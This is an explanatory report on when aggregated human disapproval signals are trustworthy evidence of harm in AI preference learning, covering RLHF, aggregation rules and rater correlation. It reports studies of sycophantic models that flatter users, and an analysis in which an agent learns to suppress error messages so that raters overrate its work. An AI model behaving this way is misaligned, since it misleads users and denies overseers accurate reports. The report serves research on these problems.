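# When aggregated human disapproval is reliable evidence of harm in preference learning

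## What disapproval signals are and how AI training uses them

Preference learning is the training of AI systems on people's judgments of their outputs. Developers use it to turn a language model that continues text into an assistant that answers questions and declines some requests. Many of these judgments are negative. A disapproval signal is any recorded negative reaction to an output or a post, such as a thumbs-down, a flag, a harm rating, a complaint or an angry reply. Developers use these signals to find harmful behaviour and train it out, which works only to the extent that people object to harmful behaviour and not to harmless behaviour.

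People sometimes dislike an assistant that does them no visible harm. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of one assistant, including one told to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful. On a benchmark that repeatedly pressed the assistant to accept a wrong answer, this version kept 81.9% accuracy, compared with 59.6% for the same model without special instructions and 8.7% for a version told to agree with the user at almost any cost. About 400 people discussed policy questions with one of the versions or took its advice on their emails. They found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, but their emails were no worse, and people changed their opinions about as often with every version. The accurate version left people less sure of their opinions more often than the uninstructed model did,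 which is a loss only if they had good reason to be sure.

People can also like an assistant that leaves them worse off. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. In one of the paper's examples, reported by the news site The Decoder, a visitor to a park without bins asks whether it was all right to hang rubbish on a tree, and OpenAI's GPT-4o calls the visitor's intention to clean up "commendable". In the study's one live test, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with either a sycophantic model or a franker one. Those who got the sycophantic model rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise mend things, yet they thought its replies were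 better and trusted it more.

### Harm, false alarms and misses

Calling the first assistant harmless and the second harmful requires an idea of harm that does not depend on how people reacted. Harm in this sense is a setback to someone's interests (health, money, safety, true belief, autonomy) that an investigator can establish without counting objections. The idea goes back to John Stuart Mill, who distinguished harm, which sets back important interests to which people have a right, from mere offence, which tends to be minor and to pass (*Mill's Moral and Political Philosophy*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). A harm also leaves someone significantly worse off than they would otherwise have been, so identifying one requires a baseline. For an AI reply, the natural baseline is the reply that a different model would have given, and Cheng and colleagues use this baseline in their comparison.

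Even so, measurements of flattery can themselves depend on disapproval. For their imagined scenarios, Cheng and colleagues used quarrels from a Reddit forum where the community had voted that the writer was in the wrong, so their standard for "too flattering" was itself a tally of disapproval. The live test did not establish who was at fault, and a person who owes no apology loses little by not apologizing. The experiment showed that participants' judgments and intentions shifted after one conversation. Damage to their relationships is plausible, but the experiment did not track it.

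When harm is defined separately from disapproval, disapproval can be wrong in two ways. A false alarm is strong disapproval of something that does little or no harm. A miss is harm that draws little disapproval, or even approval. Disapproval is reliable evidence of harm when it is clearly more common where independent measurement finds harm than where it finds none, which researchers can check. How reliable it has to be depends on the stakes. The Stanford entry suggests that the probability of harm needed to justify intervening should fall as the possible harm grows, so weak disapproval of advice about a drug dose may justify action even when equally weak disapproval of a recipe does not.

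### How many object, how strongly, and who asked them

Volume is how many people object. Converting it to a rate requires knowing how many people saw the item, since 400 thumbs-down is 40% of 1,000 readers but only 0.004% of ten million. Intensity is how strongly each person objects, which people report on a scale or researchers infer from their words. A thumbs-down doesn't record intensity, because people click the same button whether they are mildly irritated or horrified.

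It also matters whether the developer asked for the judgment. Developers ask raters, paid or volunteer, to judge outputs or prompts. Because the developer chose the raters and the items, it knows how many raters looked at an item and found nothing wrong. Flags, complaints and thumbs ratings come from users who chose to send them, and a user who sends nothing may be content or indifferent, or may have left. But users know what they wanted from the conversation, while a rater reading someone else's prompt has to guess.

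Researchers who mined chat logs found that the objections users volunteer are informative about users but hard to train on. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) traces most negative feedback to an unsatisfying answer. Training on that feedback raised scores on MTBench, a test of chat ability, but not on a harder benchmark. Part of the problem is that many objections concern one person's wishes. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and only afterwards mentions that it should be vegan. The complaint is reasonable, but a model that learned from it would start giving everyone vegan recipes. The paper therefore used a second model to discard any objection that would not apply to all users asking the same question.

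### From judgments to a trained model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which starts with a language model already trained on a large body of text and then on examples of good answers. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages that follow.

1. **Judging.** The model writes two or more replies to a prompt, and a rater picks the better one. Developers repeat this over many prompts and raters.
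2. **Fitting a reward model.** A reward model is a second model, trained to predict human judgments. It gives each reply a score, r. Under the usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two scores determines how often people prefer one reply to the other:

   P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores predict an even split, a gap of 1 predicts about 73 to 27, and a gap of 2.2 predicts 90 to 10. Training adjusts the scores until they make the recorded choices as probable as possible.
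3. **Optimising.** The language model writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. A penalty limits how much the language model changes from its original version.

The raters never state how much better the winning reply was. The reward model estimates the size of that difference from the share of raters who preferred it, so nine in ten raters who slightly prefer a reply produce the same estimate as nine in ten who found the losing reply appalling.

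*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, presents people's choices as noisy observations of one hidden reward, so disagreement counts as error. This is sensible when raters are looking for an arithmetic mistake. Halpern and colleagues argue that when raters disagree because they hold different values, fitting a reward model amounts to holding an election with a rule close to the Borda count, an old method of scoring ranked ballots. Knowingly or not, a developer who fits a reward model has chosen an aggregation rule, which is a procedure for turning many people's judgments into one score or ranking.

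### Where disapproval enters

When raters compare two replies, they can express disapproval of one only by choosing the other. This is a weak form of disapproval because one reply must lose even if both are good. If both are dangerous, the less dangerous one wins, and raters have no way to record that both were bad.

A binary label lets a person reject a single reply outright. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (Quan Cheng, 2026) argues that labels of this kind are a sounder basis for training than judgments of which reply is better. Those judgments depend endlessly on context, the paper says, and can lead models to learn agreeableness. Judgments of what is wrong instead yield a finite set of prohibitions that people can verify one by one. The paper also points to methods that train well on rejected samples alone. Its argument is persuasive when the rejected reply contains a failed calculation,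 but it does not apply to every thumbs-down, because a user who rejects a correct but unwelcome answer is expressing a preference without having verified an error.

For a harm rating, the rater answers a narrower question, usually on a graded scale, so the ratings record some of the intensity of disapproval and can mark two replies as both bad. A developer can combine these ratings with other scores in the reward. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists what the company's reward signals cover, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the reply, and explains that their relative weights shape the behaviour the model learns in training.

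Developers also use disapproval as a launch metric. Before a release, OpenAI runs A/B tests, in which a small share of users get the new model, and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, side-by-side preferences and usage. It uses these votes to help decide whether to release a finished model, whereas in training they would change the model itself. Flaws in the signal are then more serious, because the model can learn them instead of their misleading a single release decision. A developer that uses thumbs for both also loses a check, since a model that has learned to avoid thumbs-down will tend to do well in a test that counts them. OpenAI used thumbs for both in the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which it withdrew within days for sycophancy. It still views the signal favourably in general, writing that "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong."

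### Why optimisation makes a flawed signal worse

Optimisation can turn a small lean in people's judgments into a large lean in the model. In the idealised version of the final training stage, the new probability of a reply is proportional to its old probability multiplied by exp(β × r), where r is the reply's score and β is the strength of optimisation. Suppose a model is equally likely to correct a user's mistake or to agree with it, and raters prefer agreement by 55 to 45. The score gap is then 0.2. With the raters' preferences unchanged, the model agrees 55% of the time when β is 1, 88% when β is 10, and 98% when β is 20.

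In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when RLHF makes a model agree more often with users' false beliefs. Under weak optimisation, agreement grows if the reward model scores agreeing replies above correcting ones on average. The growth is largest where the original model is unsure of its answer and almost vanishes where it is already confident. Strong optimisation is harder to predict because extreme scores begin to dominate. A few agreeing replies with very high scores can increase agreement even if corrections score better on average, so a reward model that passes a check on averages may still fail as optimisation gets stronger.

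They then measured the bias towards agreement in publicly available reward models. For each prompt containing a user's mistake, they generated 64 replies that endorsed it and 64 that corrected it. The endorsing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Next they had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of candidates grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. The fall is as important as the rise because it means that optimisation also strengthens whatever the raters get right. The 30–40% figure comes from prompts with planted errors and replies generated to endorse or correct them, so it does not estimate how often ordinary conversations go wrong.

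Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may lean towards agreement because they favour the more supportive reply or share the user's misconception. They conjecture that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer, as happens with every thumbs-down in a chat window. The first explanation fits an experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), in which 500 people talked with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that Meta judged its models of user thumbs unfit for direct optimisation and used them only to help rank candidate replies.

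### Disapproval as a claim in its own right

So far, this report has treated objections only as evidence of harm. Many people would say that objections also count when no one can show a harm, because those who live with an AI system are entitled to a say in how it behaves.

Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, distinguish two reasons for giving people a say in AI alignment. The instrumental reason is that the public may know better than experts what is good for it, which would make its disapproval evidence of harm. The second reason holds even if the public is no wiser than the experts. Reasonable people disagree about values, and nobody can prove which values are correct, so whoever builds their own into a widely used system, such as an assistant that refuses to buy meat, imposes them on others without a justification that those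 others must accept. The imposition might be legitimate if everyone affected had a part in choosing the rule.

Steingrüber and Baum think the argument has force but leaves much unproven. A user who can easily switch to another assistant, or buy the meat in person, is hardly being coerced. The democratic procedure also rests on values, such as equal votes, that some participants may reject, and the rules that everyone can accept may be too minimal to govern much. Steingrüber and Baum favour some mix of expert judgment and public participation.

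A blunter reply is that a fair process can produce a bad norm. *Position* (2026) points out that majorities have endorsed discriminatory norms, and that "aggregate preference" in practice means the preferences of whichever annotators the budget covered. In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, Schuster and Kilov (2025) conclude that where moral disagreement is reasonable, RLHF provides neither good enough evidence of the right answer nor political legitimacy. Steingrüber and Baum answer that RLHF was never meant to provide legitimacy, because it is a technique for putting norms into a system, and either experts or the public could choose those norms. That seems right, but it doesn't support a developer who claims that its ratings data represents the public's views.

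People may also object because they are offended. According to the Stanford entry, the philosopher Joel Feinberg held that offence can justify restriction even without harm, much as a public nuisance can. He would weigh how serious and avoidable the offence is against how important the conduct is and what other outlets the person has. On this test, there would be less reason to restrict an insulting reply in a private chat, which the user can close, than the same words on a public screen. Simpson (2018), in *Regulating Offense, Nurturing Offense*, replies that regulating offence can produce more of it by encouraging people to take offence more readily. If that holds for chat assistants, a model that gives way whenever users object could draw more objections without any change in the harm it does.

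A developer can accept users' objections without treating them as a measurement of harm. For example, it might drop a rule against buying meat because users have a right to decide what they eat, while still doubting that the rule hurt anyone. But to count objections as votes, the developer has to ask the people affected and give each of them the same weight. A thumbs-down total doesn't do this, because it gives extra weight to users who click often and none to those who disapprove but leave without rating.

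## When many objections add up to evidence of harm

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the amount by which a set of objections should change the probability of harm. In its odds form:

   odds of harm after the evidence = odds of harm before × likelihood ratio

The odds of harm are the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm, so a probability of 5% means odds of 1 to 19. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if there is harm divided by its probability if there is none.

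Suppose 5% of an assistant's replies on some subject are harmful, and a person objects with probability 0.6 to a harmful reply and 0.3 to a harmless one. A developer shows one reply to ten people picked at random, and seven object. Each objection multiplies the odds of harm by 0.6/0.3 = 2, and each person who doesn't object multiplies them by 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. The combined likelihood ratio is 2⁷ × 0.57³, or about 24. This raises the odds of harm from 1:19 to about 24:19, and the probability from 5% to about 56%.

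So when seven of the ten people object, harm is only slightly more likely than not, because harmful replies were rare to begin with and many people object to harmless ones. If four had objected, the probability of harm would have been about 3%, because four is closer to the three objections that a harmless reply gets on average than to the six that a harmful one gets. These results depend heavily on the objection rates of 0.6 for harmful replies and 0.3 for harmless ones, which a developer can estimate only from replies already shown by other means to be harmful or harmless.

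### When a majority is right

The classic argument for trusting large numbers of people is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published in 1785. The theorem applies when a group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. It assumes *competence*, meaning that everyone has the same probability of being right and is more likely to be right than wrong, and *independence*, meaning that one person's being right doesn't change the probability that another is. If both hold, the probability that the majority is right rises with the size of the group and approaches certainty. When each person is right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of 11 is right about 75% of the time, and the majority in a group of 101 about 98%. If each person is right only 40% of the time, the majority in the group of 101 is right about 2%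 of the time.

The raters in the example are competent in this sense, since they judge 60% of harmful replies and 70% of harmless ones correctly. But even when most people don't object, objections can be good evidence of harm if they are more common than usual for harmless replies. Suppose that 10% of people object to a harmful reply and 1% to a harmless one. A majority vote would miss every harm, yet each objection multiplies the odds of harm by ten, and eight objections from 100 independent people would make harm almost certain.

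Independence is much harder to satisfy. A secret ballot stops people from influencing each other, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that their votes will still be correlated if they have common causes, such as shared evidence, shared assumptions or a hot room. Objections are also often made in public, and experiments show that people condemn more readily when they see others condemning.

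For AI ratings, an obvious common cause is that all the raters read the same reply. Dietrich and List (2004) analyzed the equivalent problem for juries in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*. If the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the crime scene, every juror sees that hair, however large the jury is. Adding jurors reduces mistakes in interpreting the evidence but doesn't correct for misleading evidence. As the jury grows, the probability of a correct verdict approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading.

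This limit can be severe. If the text of a reply is misleading about harm in one case out of five, for harmful and harmless replies alike, a verdict of harm from an unlimited number of equally competent raters has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4. That would raise a 5% probability of harm to only 17%.

### How many independent judgments a crowd contains

Correlated judgments still carry some information. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth as much as a smaller number of independent ones. If any two people's judgments have correlation ρ, the effective number of independent judgments among n people is

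   n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is 0 if the judgments are independent and 1 if they always coincide. Developers have to measure it separately among harmful replies and among harmless ones. Otherwise it would include the agreement they want, which arises because people correctly recognise harm.

With ρ = 0.3, the ten people in the example count as 10/3.7, or about 2.7, independent people. Multiplying the logarithm of the likelihood ratio by 0.27 to account for this reduces the ratio from 24 to about 2.4, and the probability of harm from 56% to about 11%.

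This scaling is an approximation. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, shows that the discount is exact for equally correlated measurements with normally distributed errors, but yes-or-no objections are not measurements of that kind. The discount is applied to the logarithm because *Phantom Evidence* (2026) shows that, in the same kind of model, the expected log-likelihood ratio is proportional to the effective number. A beta-binomial model, which is designed for correlated yes-or-no answers, gives about 10% for the same inputs, so the approximation introduces little error here.

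The table applies it to other correlations and to a much larger crowd in which the same share of people object.

| Correlation ρ | Ten people count as | Probability of harm if 7 of 10 object | Probability of harm if 700 of 1,000 object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 56% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 22% | 55% |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 11% | 13% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 9% | 9% |

The effective number can never exceed 1/ρ. Even at a correlation of ρ = 0.1, a thousand people count as only about ten independent ones. At 0.3, going from ten people to a thousand raises the effective number only from about 2.7 to 3.3.

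Real judgments can be far from independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine AI models judge whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority answer of 100 people as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine counted as about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. The correlation may be higher on datasets of rated AI replies, where *RoPoLL* (2026) reports correlations of 0.49 to 0.71 between AI judges. At those levels, no number of judges would count as much more than two independent ones.

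People seem to be less alike. Kohli estimates that ten human judges count as 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, which implies a ρ of about 0.08 to 0.16. This probably overstates their independence when they judge harm. Kohli simulated the human panels by drawing labels from the pooled answers and treated the majority of those same answers as correct, so any error that most people shared was counted as correct. In an experiment where the correct values were known, *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity* found that crowds gained very little accuracy beyond about 20 people.

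A developer usually can't estimate ρ from the complaints alone. Ten similar complaints may come from ten people who each ran into the same fault, or from ten who read one viral post about it. Bara proves that no method using only the content of reports can distinguish these cases in general. In one of Bara's experiments, AI agents wrote reports on a document, and an analysis that treated the reports as independent estimated the quantity the document was about. The analysis's uncertainty intervals contained the true value 94% of the time with one report, but only 26% of the time with 32 reports on the same document, because the repetition had made the intervals far too narrow. To discount similar complaints properly, a developer has to find out how the people complaining learned of the problem.

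### Who saw it, and who speaks up

Unlike the ten-person sample, complaints come without a count of the people who saw the reply and stayed silent. Suppose the probability of objecting is still 0.6 for a harmful reply and 0.3 for a harmless one, but only 1% of people who object send a complaint, and a reply draws seven complaints. If 1,000 people saw it, a harmful reply would have drawn about six complaints and a harmless one about three, and the likelihood ratio is 6.4 in favour of harm. If 2,000 people saw it, the expected numbers are twelve and six, and the ratio is 0.3, so the same seven complaints are evidence *against* harm. Doubling the share of objectors who complain, from 1% to 2%, would have the same effect as doubling the audience, so a developer who knows the audience size but not that share still can't interpret the count. The same difficulty applies to the thumbs votes that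 users give Anthropic's assistant Claude.

City governments have this problem too. New York's 311 service takes residents' reports of problems such as fallen trees and damaged pavements, and an area with few reports may have few problems or few people who report them. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022) proved in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* that counts of reported incidents cannot separate the two explanations if the city discards duplicate reports. Duplicates make it possible to separate them because the first report establishes that the incident exists, and the number of further reports before an inspector arrives then shows how readily people report that kind of incident in that place. In the simplest version of the method, the reporting rate is the total number of later reports divided by the total time during which people could have made them.

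Liu and colleagues applied the method to 223,416 requests about New York's street trees. For incidents of similar type and seriousness, people in some neighbourhoods reported about three times as quickly as people in others. People reported faster in neighbourhoods with higher incomes, more white residents and more graduates. For a hazardous tree in poor condition, the estimated average delay before the first report was 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. So a city that ranked neighbourhoods by complaints would favour those where people complain more readily.

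The study also gives some reason to trust complaints. Residents reported hazards about 3.3 times as fast as illegal damage to trees, and they reported a tree faster when inspectors later gave it a higher risk score. But the estimated reporting delays for damage involving roots, sewers or pavements were 111 days in Manhattan and 221 in Queens. Some of the delay may reflect lower urgency, but the city's inspectors pointed out that such damage is often underground, where residents can't see it.

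Duplicate reports are harder to find for a chat assistant. The method needs several people to come across the same incident independently, and Liu and colleagues warn that it does not easily handle private incidents such as bed bugs in a flat. Normally only one person sees a private conversation with an assistant. A developer could group conversations where the assistant made the same mistake and treat them as one incident, but users who encountered the mistake in different circumstances may differ in how readily they complain.

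A developer who acts on the first complaints to arrive introduces a further bias. *Impact of correlated information on pioneering decisions* mathematically models people who decide as soon as they have gathered enough evidence. In this model, even modest correlation between people's evidence can make a majority of the early deciders less accurate than one person picked at random.

### Harm that people cannot see

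When people cannot see a harm, more objections can be evidence that it is absent. Suppose a type of harmful reply is pleasant to read, like the flattering advice in the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, and people object to it with probability 0.2 but to harmless replies with probability 0.3. Each objection then multiplies the odds of harm by two-thirds. Starting from 5%, the probability of harm falls to about 0.5% if seven of ten people object and rises to about 17% if nobody does. A developer who assumed the original figures of 0.6 and 0.3 would have put it at 56% with seven objections and near zero with none.

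*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what RLHF does when raters see only part of what a system has done. In the main example, an AI agent installs software and the rater sees only a log. A failed installation produces an error message, unless the agent has added an instruction to suppress it, which leaves the log empty. The rater can't tell from an empty log whether the agent hid a failure or never attempted the installation. If the rater thinks hiding is unlikely, the empty log looks better than the error message, and training teaches the agent to hide its errors.

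To state this generally, let G(s) be the true value of a sequence of events s, and G_obs(s) the value that the rater expects it to have, given what they saw. With unlimited data, standard RLHF favours whatever behaviour has the highest average G_obs. The *overestimation error* is the amount by which the rater overrates what happened:

   max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

Lang and colleagues compared the behaviour that looks best to the rater with the behaviour that is best. They proved that when neither is optimal by the other's standard, and the same events always look the same to the rater, the best-looking behaviour must show *deceptive inflation*, *overjustification* or both. In deceptive inflation, the system looks better by making the rater overestimate it more. In overjustification, the system sacrifices real value to avoid being underrated. For example, an agent might fill the log with messages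 that the rater doesn't want to read, because a sceptical rater would assume that a task completed silently hadn't been done.

Adding raters would not solve this, since they would all read the same log. Knowing exactly what the raters believe is not always enough either. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so no number of comparisons can show how much people would mind the suppression. Lang and colleagues built the rater's beliefs into the training in four small simulations. The agent learned the best behaviour in three of them, whereas standard RLHF failed in all four. But real raters' beliefs are far harder to specify than those of a simulated rater with a two-step task.

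One option they mention is to combine many cheap judgments with a few expensive ones from people who can see everything. The expensive judgments would also let a developer estimate how often ordinary raters object to harmful behaviour and how often they object to harmless behaviour, and so whether the likelihood ratio is above or below 1.

### Estimating each rater's reliability

The calculations so far used the same probability of objecting for everyone, but some people object to nearly everything and others to very little. If one rater objects to 90% of harmful replies and 80% of harmless ones, an objection from that rater has a likelihood ratio of only 1.1. If another rater objects to 40% of harmful replies and 2% of harmless ones, each of their objections has a ratio of 20. Counting the two objections equally discards most of the information in the second rater's objection.

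The Dawid–Skene model estimates these rates for each rater without being told which replies are harmful. Its originators proposed it in 1979 to recover patients' true answers from recorded ones, according to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019). The usual way of fitting it starts from a rough guess, such as the majority verdict on each item, and then alternates between two steps that *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out:

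1. Use the current estimates of the raters' rates to calculate, by Bayes' rule, the probability that each item is harmful.
2. Use those probabilities to re-estimate how often each rater objects to harmful and to harmless items.

The steps repeat until the estimates settle. A rater who objects at random ends up with almost no influence, and the model reverses the votes of a rater who is reliably wrong.

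Dawid–Skene can work much better than majority vote. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated twelve annotators, two of whom deliberately gave wrong answers. With three annotators per item, Dawid–Skene was right 88.2% of the time and majority vote 81.2%. The advantage shrank to 3.0–3.5 percentage points when mediocre annotators replaced the two who deliberately gave wrong answers. It grew to 8.7–10.8 points when annotators' error rates depended on the true answer, as they do when people are better at noticing harm than at recognising harmlessness.

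The model assumes, however, that raters' errors are independent given the true answer. It estimates each rater's reliability from agreement with the others, so it can overrate raters who share an error. Suppose seven of ten raters object to blunt but correct medical advice and approve of reassuring but wrong advice, while the other three do the opposite. Because the seven agree with each other, the model will rate them as reliable and the other three as nearly always wrong. It will then count an objection from one of the three as evidence that the advice is safe.

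Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, show that a method that assumes raters are independent can fail even when it uses each rater's true error rates. They construct a case with three raters in which such a method picks the wrong answer with near-certainty. They also prove that it can keep making errors at a constant rate however many raters are added, even if every rater is better than chance. This happens when raters tend to vote as a bloc if one of the two possible answers is true, but not if the other is, and the bloc sometimes votes the wrong way. The method counts the near-unanimous vote as overwhelming evidence for the answer the bloc chose. A method that modelled the bloc would count this much agreement, in either direction, as evidence for the answer that makes raters vote together.

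In Kohli's tests on AI judges, Dawid–Skene was less accurate than a simple majority vote on one dataset (70.7% against 72.0%) and slightly more accurate on another (89.5% against 88.7%). Weighting each judge by its measured accuracy, which requires knowing some of the correct answers, hardly helped either. Across four datasets, these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of equally good but independent judges. Kohli estimates that halving the correlation between the judges would close roughly half of that gap. For harm ratings, that would mean recruiting raters who draw on different information, such as a pharmacist who looks up the dose instead of judging how careful the answer sounds.

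## How different rules combine the same objections

A developer who has collected harm ratings still has to turn them into one score for each output, and the choice of rule can decide which output looks worst. Suppose 100 raters belong to two camps that usually disagree, with 60 people in camp A and 40 in camp B. They rate the severity of three outputs from 0 (harmless) to 10:

- Output X gets a 1 from everyone in camp A and an 8 from everyone in camp B.
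- Output Y gets a 4 from all 100 people.
- Output Z gets a 10 from five members of camp B and a 0 from everyone else.

The ratings alone don't show which output does harm. X might be a joke that stirs up contempt for camp B's religion, or a true statement that camp B dislikes hearing. Y might be slightly bad financial advice, or just preachy. Z might recommend a supplement that is dangerous for people with a kidney disease that those five have, or the five might have misread it.

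| Rule | X | Y | Z | Worst output | Worst if camp B rates X at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rating | 3.8 | 4.0 | 0.5 | Y | X |
| Median rating | 1 | 4 | 0 | Y | Y |
| Borda points for badness | 135 | 155 | 10 | Y | Y |
| Copeland (majority contests judged worse) | 1 | 2 | 0 | Y | Y |
| Higher camp mean (worst group) | 8 | 4 | 1.25 | X | X |
| Lower camp mean (strict bridging) | 1 | 4 | 0 | Y | Y |
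| Highest single rating (veto) | 8 | 4 | 10 | Z | X and Z tie |
| 90th percentile of ratings | 8 | 4 | 0 | X | X |
| 99th percentile of ratings | 8 | 4 | 10 | Z | X and Z tie |

The last column shows what happens if camp B exaggerates. When its 40 members raise their rating of X from 8 to 10, the mean for X rises from 3.8 to 4.6 and X overtakes Y. The median for X stays at 1, because the people who changed their ratings were already above it.

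### What a reward model counts

Most reward models learn from comparisons without severity ratings. For the Borda points in the table, each person ranks the three outputs and gives two points to the worst and one to the next. An output's total is therefore the number of times people judge it worse than another output. If all 100 people compared every pair, they would make 200 comparisons involving Y and judge Y worse in 155 of them. They would prefer Y in the other 45, or 22.5%, compared with 32.5% for X and 95% for Z. These percentages are the outputs' *Borda scores*, the average probability that people prefer an output to the alternatives.

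Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that standard Bradley–Terry reward learning ranks outputs by their Borda scores. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a separate, freely adjustable score r for each output. Halpern and colleagues give a short version. When training has found the best scores, no small change to any one of them improves the fit. For each output y, this requires that the average win rate predicted by the scores equal the average win rate in the data:

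   average over z of 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(z)))) = Borda(y)

The left side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every output, so an output with a higher Borda score must have a higher r.

Borda scores keep the order of each person's ratings but not the size of the gaps between them. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the scores are equivalent to replacing each person's rating of an output with its percentile among that person's ratings of all the outputs, and then averaging. Camp B's 8 for X therefore counts only as "worse than Y", and the points would be the same if camp B had rated X at 4.1.

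This can hurt a small group with a lot at stake. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' main example, a company trains a college-admissions assistant on its customers' preferences. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. Suppose 20% of customers have low incomes, and the information is worth 10 points to each of them and minus 1 point to everyone else. Including it would add an average of 1.2 points per customer, but 80% of customers prefer answers without it, so the assistant learns to leave it out.

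The loss of intensity does not always matter. If people's ratings scatter around the average in the same way for every output, Borda scores and mean ratings generally produce the same order. The orders differ when some outputs are much more divisive than others, as X is than Y. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that simply favouring the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

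Real reward models don't meet the theorem's assumptions, because the same parameters score every output and changing one score changes others. As a result, a model can rank an output above an alternative that every rater prefers. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that this can happen with the best-fitting model when scores are a weighted sum of fixed features. It happens because the features that separate the two outputs matter more for fitting other comparisons.

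### Majority votes, cycles and near-duplicates

Many developers collect several judgments of each pair and keep only the majority's choice. Each comparison is then a win or a loss, so an output's average win rate, which the reward model fits, is the share of majority contests it wins. Ranking by that share is the *Copeland rule*. In the example, majorities judge Y worse than both other outputs and X worse than only Z, so Y again ranks last.

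Copeland ignores the size of each majority. The 60–40 vote that Y is worse than X counts as much as the 95–5 vote that Y is worse than Z. This is a serious loss for detecting harm, because the likelihood ratio of a set of objections depends on how many people object. One advantage of Copeland over Borda is that it always ranks an output first if that output beats each of the others in a majority contest. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) introduces a training objective that approximates Copeland by giving little extra reward for widening the gap between two scores once they are in the right order, and tests it on synthetic preferences.

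Majorities can also contradict each other. Suppose two-thirds of raters prefer reply P to Q, two-thirds prefer Q to R, and two-thirds prefer R to P. This cycle can arise even when each rater is consistent. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a two-to-one preference requires a score gap of about 0.69, so the three gaps would have to add up to about 2.08. But the score differences around a cycle always add up to zero. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use this example to show that a single score cannot fit every set of pooled preferences. They also found that a more detailed representation of the replies can make the problem worse, because a reward model that distinguishes more replies has more cycles to fit. In their experiments, which included three real preference datasets, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level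 of detail.

When preferences form a cycle, a rule can choose a random mix of replies instead of a single best one. A *maximal lottery* is a mix that people prefer, on average, at least as often as not in a comparison with any other mix. Training methods called Nash learning from human feedback aim for this mix directly. For a developer looking for harm, a cycle means the comparisons don't identify a worst output.

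Under Borda, adding a near-copy of one output can also change which output ranks worst. This matters for language models, which produce many versions of the same answer. Suppose the model also writes X′, a slightly softened X that camp A rates 0.9 and camp B rates 7.9. With four outputs to rank, each person gives three points to the worst, two to the next and one to the third. X now gets 235 points, Y 215, X′ 135 and Z 15, so X replaces Y as the worst output, although nobody has changed their mind about either. This happens because Borda uses the number of places between two outputs to measure how strongly a person distinguishes them. X′ falls between X and Y in camp B's ranking but not in camp A's, so adding it makes only camp B's view look stronger.

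Near-duplicates affect scores even when people can't tell them apart. If half the outputs in a comparison pool are versions of one answer, every other output's score mostly reflects how it compares with that answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to outputs that resemble many others. The developer has to choose how to measure similarity. The correction's guarantee also assumes that preferences change gradually as the output changes, so it would not cover a tiny edit that everyone notices, like the one that produced X′.

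### The dispute over recording intensity

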